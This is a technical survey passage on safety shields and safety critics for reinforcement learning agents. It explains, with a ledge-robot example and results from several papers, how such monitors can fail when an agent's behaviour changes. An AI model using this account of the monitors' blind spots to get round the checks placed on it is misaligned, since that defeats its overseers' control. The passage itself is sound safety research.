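The shield can prevent the record from ever including the whole characteristic set. When it blocks an action in some state, the agent produces no more sequences that contain the action there, and some of those sequences may belong to the set. Suppose the algorithm has wrongly merged a harmless step with a ledge, and the shield blocks moving forward in both places. Moving forward at the harmless step would expose the mistake, but the shield prevents the agent from doing so.

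The researchers argue for a weaker long-run result. If the agent eventually explores all the actions available to it, and its episodes are long enough to reach every state, the record will eventually contain the characteristic set for the part of the system that the shield leaves open. A shield built from that record blocks every unsafe action. The argument puts no limit on the number of accidents before then.

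It also requires the guarded agent to keep exploring. An in-context learner may settle into a routine for months and start exploring again when its context changes. The months of routine add little to the record, so even a shield that has run for a long time can have no data on the actions the agent is about to try.

### How well it worked

The researchers tested dynamic shielding on seven simulated tasks, with 30 training runs for each method and task. They compared it with training without a shield and with safe padding, an earlier method that learns a model without merging states. Dynamic shielding had the lowest average number of training episodes with undesired behaviour on every task. In a car-racing task, the number was about 77 per cent lower than without a shield and 70 per cent lower than with safe padding. In a small grid where a robot has to avoid the walls and another robot,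 it fell only from 6,996 to 5,623. Some unsafe episodes are expected because the method needs them to learn.

The effect on the trained controllers also varied. In a taxi task, 57 per cent of test episodes were free of undesired behaviour without a shield, compared with 100 per cent with one. In the grid, the shield lowered that share from 80 to 73 per cent and the average reward from 0.37 to 0.07. Waga and colleagues suggest that the shield blocked some useful exploration there because it generalised too far from earlier accidents. All the agents learned by changing their weights, so the experiments don't show what happens when an agent with a settled routine suddenly departs from it.

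### A shield that keeps the agent on a familiar route

If every possible transition is known in advance, the shield's model will not miss a successor state, but past behaviour can still affect its probability estimates. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, estimating a range for each transition probability from the agent's record and rebuilding the shield at regular intervals. If an action's risk lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a cautious shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and permits it.

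A cautious shield can't distinguish an action known to be risky from one the agent has hardly tried. In a simulated task where an aircraft had to avoid another plane, the agent visited high-reward states often, so their ranges narrowed and they looked safer than unexplored states. The shield then kept the agent on the imperfect route it had found first, even though a safer one may have existed. The most cautious shields therefore didn't always lead to the safest policies.

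The frequency of updates also affected safety. In the aircraft task, the final policy had an unsafe episode with probability 12.9 per cent when the researchers rebuilt the shield every 250 episodes, and 7.0 per cent when they rebuilt it every 2,000. Frequent updates were safer in a task where the agent had to avoid falling into a gravity well, with a probability of 0.0 per cent, compared with 8.2 per cent for rare updates. No interval was best for all five environments.

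Brorholt and colleagues let the agent choose at random from all actions, including blocked ones, 5 per cent of the time, to collect data that the shield would otherwise prevent it from collecting. When they limited these random choices to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route, and in two environments it missed better routes. The unrestricted choices improve the model, but the shield's limits don't apply to them, so somebody has to either run the agent in a simulator for these choices or accept the accidents they may cause.

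### A gap that the old behaviour avoided

Engineers can also write an abstraction by hand, from what they know about motors, brakes and floors. Years of safe operation may then convince them that the abstraction is sound, even though the agent has never been in a situation where it fails.

Suppose the engineers in the ledge example assumed that a retreat always leads from Edge to Back, and the robot has since retreated 10,000 times without slipping, each time having left its load at Back. Those retreats are strong evidence about how an empty robot behaves, but almost no evidence about a loaded one. Then something in the robot's context gives it a reason to carry crates to the edge, and with a crate it sometimes slips as it turns round. The abstraction doesn't distinguish a loaded robot from an empty one, so the shield permits the approach and the retreat, and the robot falls.

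A program can compare every observed step with the abstraction and raise an alarm if the abstraction does not allow the new state. One such step proves the abstraction wrong. At the ledge, the first alarm would come with the first fall. Engineers can get earlier warnings from a more detailed model. If the model limits how far the wheels may slide, for example, a loaded robot might exceed that limit several times before it fell. Engineers can also have the shield block loaded approaches until somebody has tested them. The shield then accounts for the limits of the evidence, but it also blocks some actions that are probably safe.

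### States that the sensors can't distinguish

A complete list of transitions helps little if the shield is wrong about the current state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that keeps a set of all states consistent with the actions and observations so far. It permits an action only if the agent can still avoid failure after every observation that might follow. In fog, for example, the robot may not be able to tell Back from Edge. If driving forward would take it from Back to Edge but from Edge to Fallen, the shield must block driving forward in both places.

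The set depends on which transitions are possible but not on their probabilities. If the model leaves out a real transition, the robot's true state can drop out of the set, and the shield will permit actions that are safe only in the states that remain.

The robot's habits would affect this calculation only if engineers used them to narrow the set, for instance by removing Edge because the early robot seldom stood there. Carr and colleagues also found that agents given the set of possible states but no shield still made unsafe choices.

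### People and machines that react

Other people and agents are part of the environment, and they may respond to the new behaviour. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pedestrians who cross in front of a slow car. Their movements are poor evidence of what they will do when the car accelerates, so a model of pedestrians that has been accurate so far can become wrong because the car's behaviour has changed.

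The paper is about conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past prediction errors into a safety margin. Suppose a car's software predicts the paths of 99 pedestrians, and engineers record the largest error on each path. If they use the 90th smallest of these errors as the margin, the largest error on the next pedestrian's path will fall within it with probability at least 90 per cent. This requires the next path to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that the paths are equally likely to occur in any order. A change in the car's driving breaks this condition.

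Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues restore the guarantee by assuming a limit on how strongly people react. Suppose a change of 1 metre per second squared in the car's acceleration can shift a pedestrian's path by at most 0.5 metres. If the recorded margin is 1.2 metres and the new plan changes the acceleration by at most 0.4 metres per second squared, a margin of 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.4 metres is enough. The car then drives with the new plan, and the engineers record new paths and repeat the calculation. Each plan is safe with the chosen probability and confidence if the first margin was valid and the limit on reactions is correct. Data from one way of driving can't establish that limit, because it describes how much people's paths change when the driving changes.

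The planner keeps each plan fixed while it collects data, but an in-context learner may change its driving mid-trip, before anybody has recorded enough paths under its current behaviour. To use the method, engineers would have to restrict how much the agent's commands can differ from those in the recorded data.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) studies what happens when engineers keep recalibrating the margin. A new margin changes how the vehicle moves, other agents respond, and their responses change the prediction errors used to calculate the next margin. The paper proves that this process converges if each change in the margin leads to a smaller change in the next one. For example, the margins approach 2 metres if each is 1 metre plus half the previous one, but grow without limit if each is 1 metre plus 1.2 times the previous one. In simulations with two or three agents,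 recalibration raised success rates by up to 9.6 per cent compared with other methods based on conformal prediction. But *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that such convergence does not establish that the margin is valid after each policy update.

A shield can avoid calibration by allowing for every possible reaction, as the shield in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* does with its opponent. Suppose a car's shield assumes that a pedestrian may walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. This covers a pedestrian who hesitates or hurries because of the car's new driving style, but not one who starts to run. Raising the assumed maximum speed would cover running too, but the car would then have to slow down for everyone who might run.

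## Safety critics that assume the agent will go on as before

A safety critic estimates the risk of an action from experience, whereas a shield calculates it from a model of the environment. Engineers record what an agent did and how its runs ended, then train a network to predict the probability of failure from a state and an action. That probability also depends on what the agent does afterwards, so every safety critic contains an assumption about later actions. If a critic assumes that the agent will keep behaving as it did in the training data, its predictions can become wrong when the behaviour changes.

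### What happens after the action

An on-policy critic, written Q^π(s, a), gives the probability of failure if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy π from then on. Its values satisfy

Q^π(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V^π(s′),

V^π(s′) = Σ π(a′ | s′) · Q^π(s′, a′),

where the first sum runs over next states and the second over next actions, and V^π is 1 in every failure state. The guarded policy appears in the second line, as the weights of an average.

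Changing that line gives two other critics. Replacing π with a fixed fallback policy β gives Q^β, the risk of taking action a and then handing control to the fallback. Replacing the average over next actions with the minimum gives the optimal critic Q\*, the risk of taking action a and then behaving as safely as possible. Shields with a risk threshold calculate Q\* from a model.

No policy can be safer than the safest continuation, so the optimal risk Q\* is never higher than Q^π, the risk under any policy π. If an exact optimal critic gives an action a high risk, the action is dangerous for every agent. A low risk means only that a safe continuation exists, and the agent might not take it. In a system without randomness, the exact optimal values identify the states outside the winning region. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes these as the largest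 set of unsafe states.

### The critic at the ledge

The robot at the ledge needs two steps for one trip, one to approach Edge and one to act there. The table below gives the exact probabilities of a fall within two steps. The fallback in the third row always leans over the edge, with a 1 per cent chance of falling.

| Critic | Assumed behaviour at Edge | Risk of approaching from Back | Risk of probing at Edge |
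|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy, early robot | always retreats | 0 | 0.5 |
| On-policy, later robot | probes with probability 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Fixed fallback | always leans | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Optimal | always retreats | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose engineers train an on-policy critic on the early robot and use it to approve each trip to the edge, with a risk limit of 0.1. The critic estimates the risk of approaching as 0, which is correct at the time. After the robot learns to probe, the critic's estimate is still 0, though two trips in five now end in a fall. If the engineers instead train the critic on a log with equal numbers of early and later trips, its estimate is 0.2, which is wrong for both periods.

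The critic could still prevent these falls if it also checked the robot's actions at Edge and gave probing its true risk of 0.5. It would then block the probe, and the robot could retreat. But the early robot never probed, so the log contains no evidence about that action, and any value the network gives it is extrapolated from other actions. The log contains no falls either, so a network that returned 0 for every state and action would fit it perfectly.

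A change of behaviour can also make a critic too strict. A critic trained on the later robot assigns a risk of 0.4 to approaching and blocks the trip. If the robot's context then led it to retreat every time, the critic would keep blocking trips that had become harmless. Because the robot was blocked, it could not make the safe visits needed to correct the estimate.

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) warn in *Learning to be Safe* that a critic trained on an agent's whole learning history may become too pessimistic. Early in that history the policy is nearly random, so a careful action may be followed by a fall that later reckless actions in the same run caused. The critic then rates the careful action as dangerous.

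### How much a change of policy can change the risk

A small change in behaviour can have a large effect over many steps. The total variation distance between two policies in a state is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. For the early and later robots at Edge, it is 0.8. Suppose two policies differ by at most δ in every state and with every possible context. A bound on the difference between their failure probabilities follows from running them side by side:

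1. Both runs start in the same state. It is possible to draw the two actions jointly, without changing either policy's probabilities, so that they are the same with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. If the actions are the same, the environment's random outcome can also be the same in both runs, which leaves them in the same state with the same history.
3. The runs therefore stay identical for T steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^T.
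4. Identical runs either both fail or both avoid failure, so the two failure probabilities can differ by at most the probability that the runs separate.

If F(T) is the probability of failure within T steps, this gives

|F^π(T) − F^π′(T)| ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^T.

With δ = 0.05 and T = 20, the failure probabilities of the old and new policies can differ by at most 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. If an exact critic puts the old policy's failure probability at 1 per cent, the new policy's is therefore guaranteed only to be at most 65 per cent. To limit the difference to one percentage point over 20 steps, δ would have to be about 0.0005.

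Tightening the bound requires information about the environment. Suppose one action always causes failure, the old policy never takes it, and the new policy takes it with probability 0.05 at every step. The new policy then fails within 20 steps with probability 0.64, exactly as much as the bound allows. The difference is smaller in an environment where the new policy's actions are less likely to cause failure. For a single action at Edge, the bound is 0.8 and the actual difference is 0.4.

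Engineers who train an agent can limit δ by making small updates to its weights. They can't do this for an in-context learner with frozen weights, and a single new item in its context may completely change its behaviour in one state. A small average difference across a log does not bound δ, because the difference may still be large in a state the agent seldom visited.

### A bound that uses a fixed fallback

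The critic of a fixed fallback can support a guarantee that does not depend on δ. Let V^β(s, t) be the probability that the fallback fails within t steps from state s, and let Q^β(s, a, t) be the same probability if the first action is a. The monitor executes the agent's action only if

Q^β(s, a, t) ≤ V^β(s, t) + ε,

and otherwise executes the fallback's action.

At each step, the expected risk of handing control to the fallback rises by at most ε. After T steps no time remains, so this risk is 1 if the system has failed and 0 if it has not. The probability of failure within T steps is therefore at most

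V^β(s₀, T) + T · ε,

where s₀ is the starting state. With a fallback that never fails from s₀, an ε of 0.001 and 20 steps, the limit is 2 per cent for every guarded policy.

*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) proves a similar result for reward. A fixed teacher takes over from a student when the student's choice would lose too much value, as measured by the teacher's value function. The combined behaviour then earns at most ε/(1 − γ) less than the teacher alone, where γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The paper derives a corresponding limit on the penalty for accidents during training.

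These results hold only if the values for the fallback are accurate and the monitor can impose the fallback. The same conditions apply to the barriers that So and colleagues built from policy values.

### Training a critic on the behaviour it permits

Srinivasan and colleagues filtered the agent's actions during data collection to keep reckless early behaviour from distorting the critic. They removed every action whose risk, as estimated by the critic, exceeded a limit ε. They then trained the critic on the resulting runs, so it estimated the risk of the agent and the filter together. They did this pre-training where failures were acceptable, and the agent favoured actions just below the limit to show where the boundary lay. They then used the critic to filter the agent's actions while the agent learned a harder task.

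The paper claims that every policy filtered in this way has a discounted failure probability of at most ε, which means that distant failures count for less. Its proof uses four assumptions:

- The critic gives the true failure probability for every state and action in its experience.
- Any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above ε.
- The pre-training data cover all states and actions that occur during the new task.
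- Every safe state has an action that leads to another safe state.

The guarantee depends largely on the second assumption, which means that, apart from the effect of discounting, an exact critic removes every action that could cause failure at the next step. As long as every state has a permitted action, the guarantee then holds whichever one the policy prefers, much as with a shield that allows no risk. The assumption is false if, for example, the robot can lean with a 1 per cent chance of falling and ε is 5 per cent. The filter may then let the robot lean at every step, and the total risk of a fall grows with each one.

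Because of the coverage assumption, the guarantee still depends on the robot's past behaviour. If the robot never probed during pre-training and starts to probe later, the theorem no longer applies. Srinivasan and colleagues made the four assumptions for the proof, not for their experiments, and they list actions outside the training data as future work.

The experiments covered three simulated tasks. In a navigation task with lava on both sides of a narrow bridge, the agent fell in only 1 per cent of the time while learning. A four-legged robot practised at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to run at 0.4. It fell about 5 per cent of the time with the critic and about three times as often without it. A robot hand turning a cube dropped it less often with the critic than with any other method tested, but did the task less well than an agent without a critic. Because the task changed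 and the agent kept learning, these experiments test the critic on new behaviour, but the new tasks closely resembled the old ones and the critic also shaped what the agent learned.

### Overestimating the risk on purpose

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a critic trained to overestimate risk and updated together with the agent's policy. Besides reducing the usual prediction error, training raises the critic's risk estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the record. If the policy starts to favour an action that is rare in the record, the estimate for that action goes up. Before each step, the agent draws actions from its policy until it finds one whose estimated risk is within the limit. If it finds none after 100 draws, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

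This correction works only if training includes the new behaviour. At the ledge, the early robot's policy and its record both contain only retreats from Edge, so the increase and the decrease cancel out, and neither affects the estimate for probing. A critic trained this way and then left unchanged would have no deliberate safety margin for probing, which is what the later robot does.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit how much the policy may change in one update. Their theorem states that, with high probability, the new policy's failure probability is at most

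χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2κ) · γ · A/(1 − γ)².

Here χ is the failure probability that the engineers accept, ζ is the error from using a finite sample, and Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates risk. The last term accounts for the change of policy. In it, κ is the upper limit on the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, and A is the largest expected effect that the new policy's choice has on risk in any one state.

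The last term can be very large. If γ is 0.99 and κ is 0.0001, it is about 140 times A, so it exceeds 1 if A is more than about 0.7 per cent. The overestimate can offset some of this, but a theorem that needs such small steps is little help with an agent that changes abruptly. The method did better in practice than the formula might suggest, reducing failures by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods on simulated robot navigation, manipulation and locomotion tasks. Some failures during training are unavoidable, according to the paper, because the critic learns what failure is only when the agent fails.

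### Simulating the guarded policy

A monitor can also estimate risk by running the agent's policy in a simulation. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a learned world model. When the agent proposes an action, their shield

1. starts 512 simulated runs with that action,
2. continues each for 15 steps with actions from the agent's policy,
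3. uses safety critics to estimate the cost of what would follow, which extends the look-ahead to 30 steps, and
4. permits the action if at least 99 per cent of the runs appear safe, and otherwise uses a backup policy trained to avoid failures.

The shield is designed to keep the probability of safety at 90 per cent or higher over the look-ahead period. The extra nine percentage points allow for sampling error. If the simulation were exact and complete, an estimate from 512 runs would be off by more than nine points at most once in about 2,000 calculations.

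The result for a learned simulation requires its transitions to be close to the real ones. If the total variation distance between them is at most δ in every state, the bound over T steps is 1 − (1 − δ)^T, which is close to T · δ for small δ. With a margin of 0.09 and 30 steps, δ can therefore be at most about 0.09/30 = 0.003. Each transition combines the agent's choice with the environment's response, so a simulation with the wrong policy can fail this requirement even if its physics is perfect. At Edge, the early robot always moves to Back, while the later one falls with probability 0.4. The distance between these transitions is 0.4, more than a hundred times the limit.

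The monitor would have to run the frozen network with the agent's actual context, and add each simulated observation and reward to that context, to simulate an in-context learner correctly. Such a simulation would predict no falls after an approach with the early context, and a fall in 40 per cent of runs with the later context. The critic that estimates what happens after the simulation ends would also need the history as input, or it would again assume that the agent will go on as before.

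Goodall and Belardinelli tested their shielding method on five Atari games while the agent, the world model and the critics were all learning. Over 10 million steps in a kung-fu game, the agent committed 427,476 violations without the shield and 10,936 with it. In the car-racing game Enduro, the shield reduced violations only from 167,933 to 132,147. The shielded agent's best score was higher than the unshielded one's in three games and about the same in the other two. These figures come from one training run per game, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Goodall and Belardinelli also warn that the method gives few guarantees early in training, because it has to learn every component from scratch.

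### Searching all continuations instead

A shield can avoid using the agent's policy in its look-ahead by trying every sequence of actions. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021), the shield uses the game's emulator before each move to run all continuations up to a fixed length and label each one safe or unsafe. It uses the agent's preferences only to choose among the actions that pass this check.

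The rule for passing an action determines how strict such a shield is. Giacobbe and colleagues describe the method as choosing an action whose continuations are all safe, while Goodall and Belardinelli describe it as a search for a safe path. At the ledge, with a two-step look-ahead, requiring every continuation to be safe would block the robot from approaching, because it might probe next. Requiring only one safe continuation would let it approach, because it could then retreat, and the shield would block a probe on the following step. Neither rule depends on what the robot is likely to do.

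The researchers wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games and tested agents trained with several leading methods. Every agent violated 24 of the properties. With the shield, all the agents satisfied the properties that need little foresight, and the shield also prevented violations of some harder ones.

The search needs far more computation as the look-ahead grows. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of five actions and a million billion sequences of fifteen. Sampling 512 runs of a single policy takes far less computation. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) reports that the earlier shield looked five steps ahead. It illustrates the danger of a short search with a robot near a conveyor belt that leads to a vat of acid. If the robot can foresee only two steps, it may step onto the belt before the acid comes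 within range, and by then it can't escape. A critic can cover a longer period than the short search, but its estimate may be wrong, whereas the search gives a guarantee for every policy up to its horizon.

### Learning the safest continuation

Recent work learns Q\* to try to give a critic a long horizon without making it depend on the agent's policy. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), reinforcement learning can approximate such values even when the system returns only the next state and there is no mathematical description of its dynamics. Training produces two networks. The first, the critic, estimates the risk of each action. The second supplies the safest action it can find, which the critic uses to calculate the value of the next state.

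*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. Its critic is a learned counterpart of the value used in reachability analysis. For each action, the critic estimates the worst harm that will occur if the robot then behaves as safely as possible. Harm is positive when part of the robot is inside a protected area, such as the space around a person. Another network changes the robot's proposed action as little as possible while keeping the estimated harm at or below zero. If no action achieves this, the network favours the one with the least estimated harm.

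In a walking task, 99.95 per cent of 4,096 runs were safe with the filter, compared with 80.37 per cent without it, and the robot kept 97 per cent of its reward. In a harder task, where each run began with a push, the filter raised the share of safe runs from 21.53 to 85.45 per cent, and the robot sometimes gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area. A simpler barrier method, which treated the robot's body as a single moving point, reached 84.52 per cent with the best of four settings.

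Zhang and colleagues also came close to replacing the guarded policy by keeping a trained filter fixed and training a new policy with it in place. In a simple task in which an object must stay between two limits, runs that started from states where safety was possible stayed safe 99.98 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent with the original policy. In a simulated driving task, every run was safe with either policy. The filter thus worked for a policy that had no part in its training. But the new policy had the same task as the old one and learned with the filter's corrections, so the experiment doesn't show whether the filter would still work if an agent suddenly pursued something else.

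The optimal critic is defined without reference to the agent's policy, but a learned critic still depends on which policies produced its training data. The filter in *FAITH* did worse when the researchers removed from its training data the runs that the backup network had controlled. In the simple task, the average share of safe runs fell from 100 to 83.87 per cent, with large differences between training runs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happened because the critic had to judge actions unlike those in its data. They also state that their controller has no formal safety guarantee, because of learning errors and the discounting used in training.

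Taking the minimum over actions can make such errors worse. If a critic trained on the early robot's log wrongly assigns probing a lower risk than retreating, the minimum selects probing as the safest continuation, and its false value is then used to estimate the risk of earlier actions. In their humanoid experiments, Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by penalising backup actions that differed from those in the record.

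Some filters use a pessimistic estimate of safety. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes one for a robot hand that must turn an object without dropping it. The filter predicts a range of safety values and uses the average of the worst part of that range. This guards against the kinds of bad luck found in the training data, but it may not help with an action missing from the data, because the predicted range for that action can also be wrong.

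*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) instead treats a lack of evidence as a failure, as the uncertainty-aware filter for camera images does. The filter is trained in simulations that use several learned models of the environment, and uncertainty is measured by how much those models disagree. As the agent collects more data, the models disagree less and the filter permits more actions. At the ledge, such a filter should block probing if the models disagree about what a probe would do.

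The researchers tested the method on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and walking on two legs. The method had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than the methods they compared it with. In the cart task, no training run had more than one failure. An agent without a safety mechanism earned more reward in both tasks.

The filter is meant to work for any policy, but training it on every policy is impossible. Eisele and colleagues train it on a mixture of the agent's current policy with random variations and purely random behaviour. They note that the critic is more accurate in situations that occur often in its training. A new behaviour that random variation would seldom produce, such as a long sequence of deliberate steps towards a limit, can therefore take the agent to states that were rare in training, even though the filter's definition of safety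 does not depend on the agent's earlier behaviour.

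## Safety critics that read the agent's context

A critic that sees only the state has to give one risk estimate for approaching Edge, although the true risk is 0 early in the robot's context and 0.4 later. A critic that also receives the context H can give both answers. If it is exact, its values satisfy

Q(s, H, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, H, a) · Σ π(a′ | s′, H′) · Q(s′, H′, a′),

where H′ is the context with the latest step added, and the value in a failure state is 1. The probabilities P depend on H as well, because the context may reveal something about the environment, such as where an obstacle is.

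The formula still depends on the agent's policy, but here the policy is the fixed map from states and contexts to actions. When the robot starts probing, only the input H changes, so nobody needs to retrain the critic. An exact critic of this kind would remain correct for every behaviour that the context can produce in this network, but it could be wrong for a different network.

Such a critic is hard to learn because it has to generalise from the contexts it was trained on. If none of those contexts contained another robot's records, the training data do not determine what the critic will output when such records appear.

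### A budget for every test episode

Research on this problem mostly limits cost rather than the probability of failure. Moeini and colleagues define safe in-context reinforcement learning as a constrained problem over K episodes of a task that the agent has not seen in training. If Gₖ is the total reward in episode k and Cₖ the total cost, the agent should

maximise E[G₁ + … + G_K], subject to E[Cₖ] ≤ δ for every k,

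where δ is the budget. The limit applies to the first episode too, when the agent knows least about the task. But it limits an average. An agent whose episode costs 50 in one run out of ten and nothing in the other nine meets a budget of 5.

Their training method, SCARED, gives a transformer its remaining budget as an extra input and trains it on many tasks. The standard way to enforce a limit in training is to put a price λ on cost, called a Lagrange multiplier. With a separate price for each episode, engineers would have to fix the number of episodes in advance, and training would seldom adjust the prices of the later ones. A single price would go on penalising episodes that already meet the limit. SCARED uses a single price but charges it only for overspending:

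E[G₁ + … + G_K] − λ · Σ max(0, E[Cₖ] − δ).

Training alternates between improving the policy under the current penalty weight and adjusting that weight, which rises if the worst episode exceeds the cost limit and falls if it is under. Moeini and colleagues prove that if training converges, the policy meets the limit in every episode and earns as much reward as any other policy that does so. The proof assumes that returns and costs are bounded and vary continuously with the policy, and that suitable penalty weights exist. It does not show that training will converge. Because the training tasks differ from those in deployment, even perfect results in training would not establish that the agent stays within the limit on a new task.

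### Hidden obstacles and hidden speed limits

The benchmarks require the agent to learn about danger from its own record. SafeDarkRoom adds obstacles to the grid with the invisible goal, for instance 25 on a nine-by-nine grid. The agent can't see them and incurs a cost of 1 each time it steps on one. Two other benchmarks, Point and Car, use simulated robots that have to find a goal without sensing it or the obstacles from a distance. In the last two, HalfCheetah and Ant, simulated animals run with a speed limit that differs from task to task.

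In the grid and robot tasks, goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre during training and mostly near the edge during testing. With the setting used for the grid, a cell four steps from the centre was about 0.14 times as likely to be drawn as the centre cell in training, and about 7.4 times as likely in testing. The test layouts were therefore rare but possible in training. The paper proves that the two distributions separate completely only as the concentration goes to infinity. In the running tasks, the test speeds were new but came from the same range as the training speeds.

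SCARED's return rose and its cost fell over the episodes in all five environments. A larger cost budget led to more reward, and the highest cost in any episode followed the budget closely. Two comparison methods that update their weights on each new task did not adjust their behaviour to the budget in this way.

SCARED trains a critic to predict future cost, but uses it only to improve the policy. After deployment, nothing compares a proposed action with the remaining budget. The network receives that budget as an input, and the agent keeps to it only as far as the frozen network has learned to respond to it.

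### Imitating a teacher with a budget

A network can also learn to use a budget by imitating a teacher. At every step it receives its history, a target for the reward it should still earn, and the remaining budget as a cost target, and it learns to predict what the teacher did in that situation. Earlier versions imitated the learning histories of a safe reinforcement learning algorithm, and their return stayed below zero in both running tasks.

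Kwon and colleagues changed the teacher in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* so that it explores more when it has more budget left, and they drew a new budget for each history. The histories for the dark room then reached all 400 cells of a 20-by-20 grid of reward targets and remaining budgets, compared with 179 when every history had the same budget. The student earned more reward in that task, and the share of episodes over budget fell by 8.5 percentage points. This supports the idea that an agent handles a situation better if its training data included similar ones. The evidence from the other environments is weaker, since costs rose in some and fell in others. Even the stronger version of the teacher exceeded the budget in 5 to 13 per cent of episodes.

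The paper adds a correction called A-Lag, which runs after deployment. A small extra network predicts the immediate cost of each action, and A-Lag multiplies the action's probability by exp(−λ · predicted cost). The weight λ starts at 0, rises after an episode that went over budget and falls after one that stayed under. A-Lag can therefore respond to an unpredicted change in the agent's behaviour, but only after the change has raised the cost of an episode. Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a fixed context, raising λ never raises the average predicted cost. They point out that this does not guarantee that the agent meets its budget, because different actions lead to different contexts and the network predicts only one step ahead.

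A-Lag had a lower average cost than plain imitation in all five environments and a lower final return in four. However, a lower average cost did not always mean fewer or smaller violations. In HalfCheetah, A-Lag went over budget in 15.8 per cent of episodes, compared with 12.3 per cent for plain imitation. In Ant, it reduced the share of episodes over budget from 35.6 to 18.4 per cent, but those episodes exceeded the budget by about 12 instead of 6.

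### Comparing predicted cost with the remaining budget

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add a check on each action that looks beyond its immediate cost. Their method, the latent Q-barrier shield, trains its networks together with a SCARED policy and then freezes everything. When the agent has to act, the shield

1. uses an encoder to turn the context H and the state s into a list of numbers Z,
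2. has four critics predict the cost of action a over the rest of the episode, and takes the highest prediction, Q⁺(Z, a),
3. subtracts this from the remaining budget B to get the barrier, b(a) = B − Q⁺(Z, a), and
4. multiplies the action's probability by exp(b(a)) if the barrier is negative, leaves it alone otherwise, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Taking the highest of the four critics' predictions reduces the chance that one critic's underestimate lets an unsafe action through. The critics read the context through the encoder, so the barrier for the same action in the same state can change as the agent gains experience.

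Suppose a fall from the ledge costs 10, the robot has a budget of 3, and this is the last step of the episode. An exact critic predicts a cost of 5 for probing and 0 for retreating, so probing has a barrier of −2 and retreating has one of 3. The later robot probes with probability 0.8. The shield multiplies this by e⁻², or about 0.135, which gives 0.108, and leaves the 0.2 for retreating unchanged. After rescaling, the robot probes with probability 0.108/0.308, or about 35 per cent. Its chance of falling drops from 40 to about 18 per cent, but not to zero, even though the critic correctly predicted that probing would exceed the budget.

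A hard version of the shield removes every over-budget action and, if none remains, takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. This version would make the robot retreat. In the experiments, the hard and soft versions performed similarly in most environments. Kwon and colleagues prefer the soft version because, with a sharp cut-off, a small error in the critic can change whether an action is removed.

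### The theorem and its two errors

The paper proves a lower limit on how much room the budget will leave after the next step. Let b′ be the remaining budget at that point minus the lowest predicted cost among the actions then under consideration. For whichever action a the agent takes,

b′ ≥ b(a) − Δ − L · ε.

The Bellman error Δ measures whether the critic's predictions are consistent over time. It is the amount by which the actual cost of the step, plus the lowest prediction for what should come next, exceeds the original prediction. The term L · ε accounts for errors in a learned model's forecast of the next encoding Z. Here ε limits how far the forecast is from the real encoding, and L limits how much the critic's prediction can change for a given difference between encodings.

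A numerical example shows where each term comes from.

- The budget is 10 and the critic predicts a cost of 7 for the action, so b(a) = 3.
- The step costs 4, which leaves a budget of 6.
- In the forecast situation, the cheapest action has a predicted cost of 5. The total is 4 + 5 = 9, so Δ = 9 − 7 = 2.
- In the real situation, the cheapest action has a predicted cost of 5.5, so the forecast error accounts for another 0.5.
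- The new margin is b′ = 6 − 5.5 = 0.5, which equals 3 − 2 − 0.5.

The errors can add up over an episode. Kwon and colleagues show that the total cost exceeds the budget by at most the sum of three amounts over all steps, minus the margin at the start. Two of them are Δ and L · ε. The third is the difference between the predicted cost of the action taken and the lowest predicted cost among the available actions, which is zero only if the agent always takes the action with the lowest predicted cost. If these amounts add up to 0.1 per step and the starting margin is zero, an episode of 75 steps may exceed the budget by up to 7.5.

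### Why this is not a certificate

The inequality holds for any chosen action, but the guarantee still depends on the agent's policy, because the policy affects the size of the errors. The theorem assumes the limit ε only along the trajectories under consideration, and Δ is the critic's actual error on a given step. An agent that behaves differently will follow other trajectories, where both ε and Δ can be larger. In a related check on the test runs, the critic's prediction was high enough on 71 to 90 per cent of steps, depending on the environment. The check discounts later costs, so it does not measure Δ exactly, but it suggests that errors were common even on the benchmark's own tasks.

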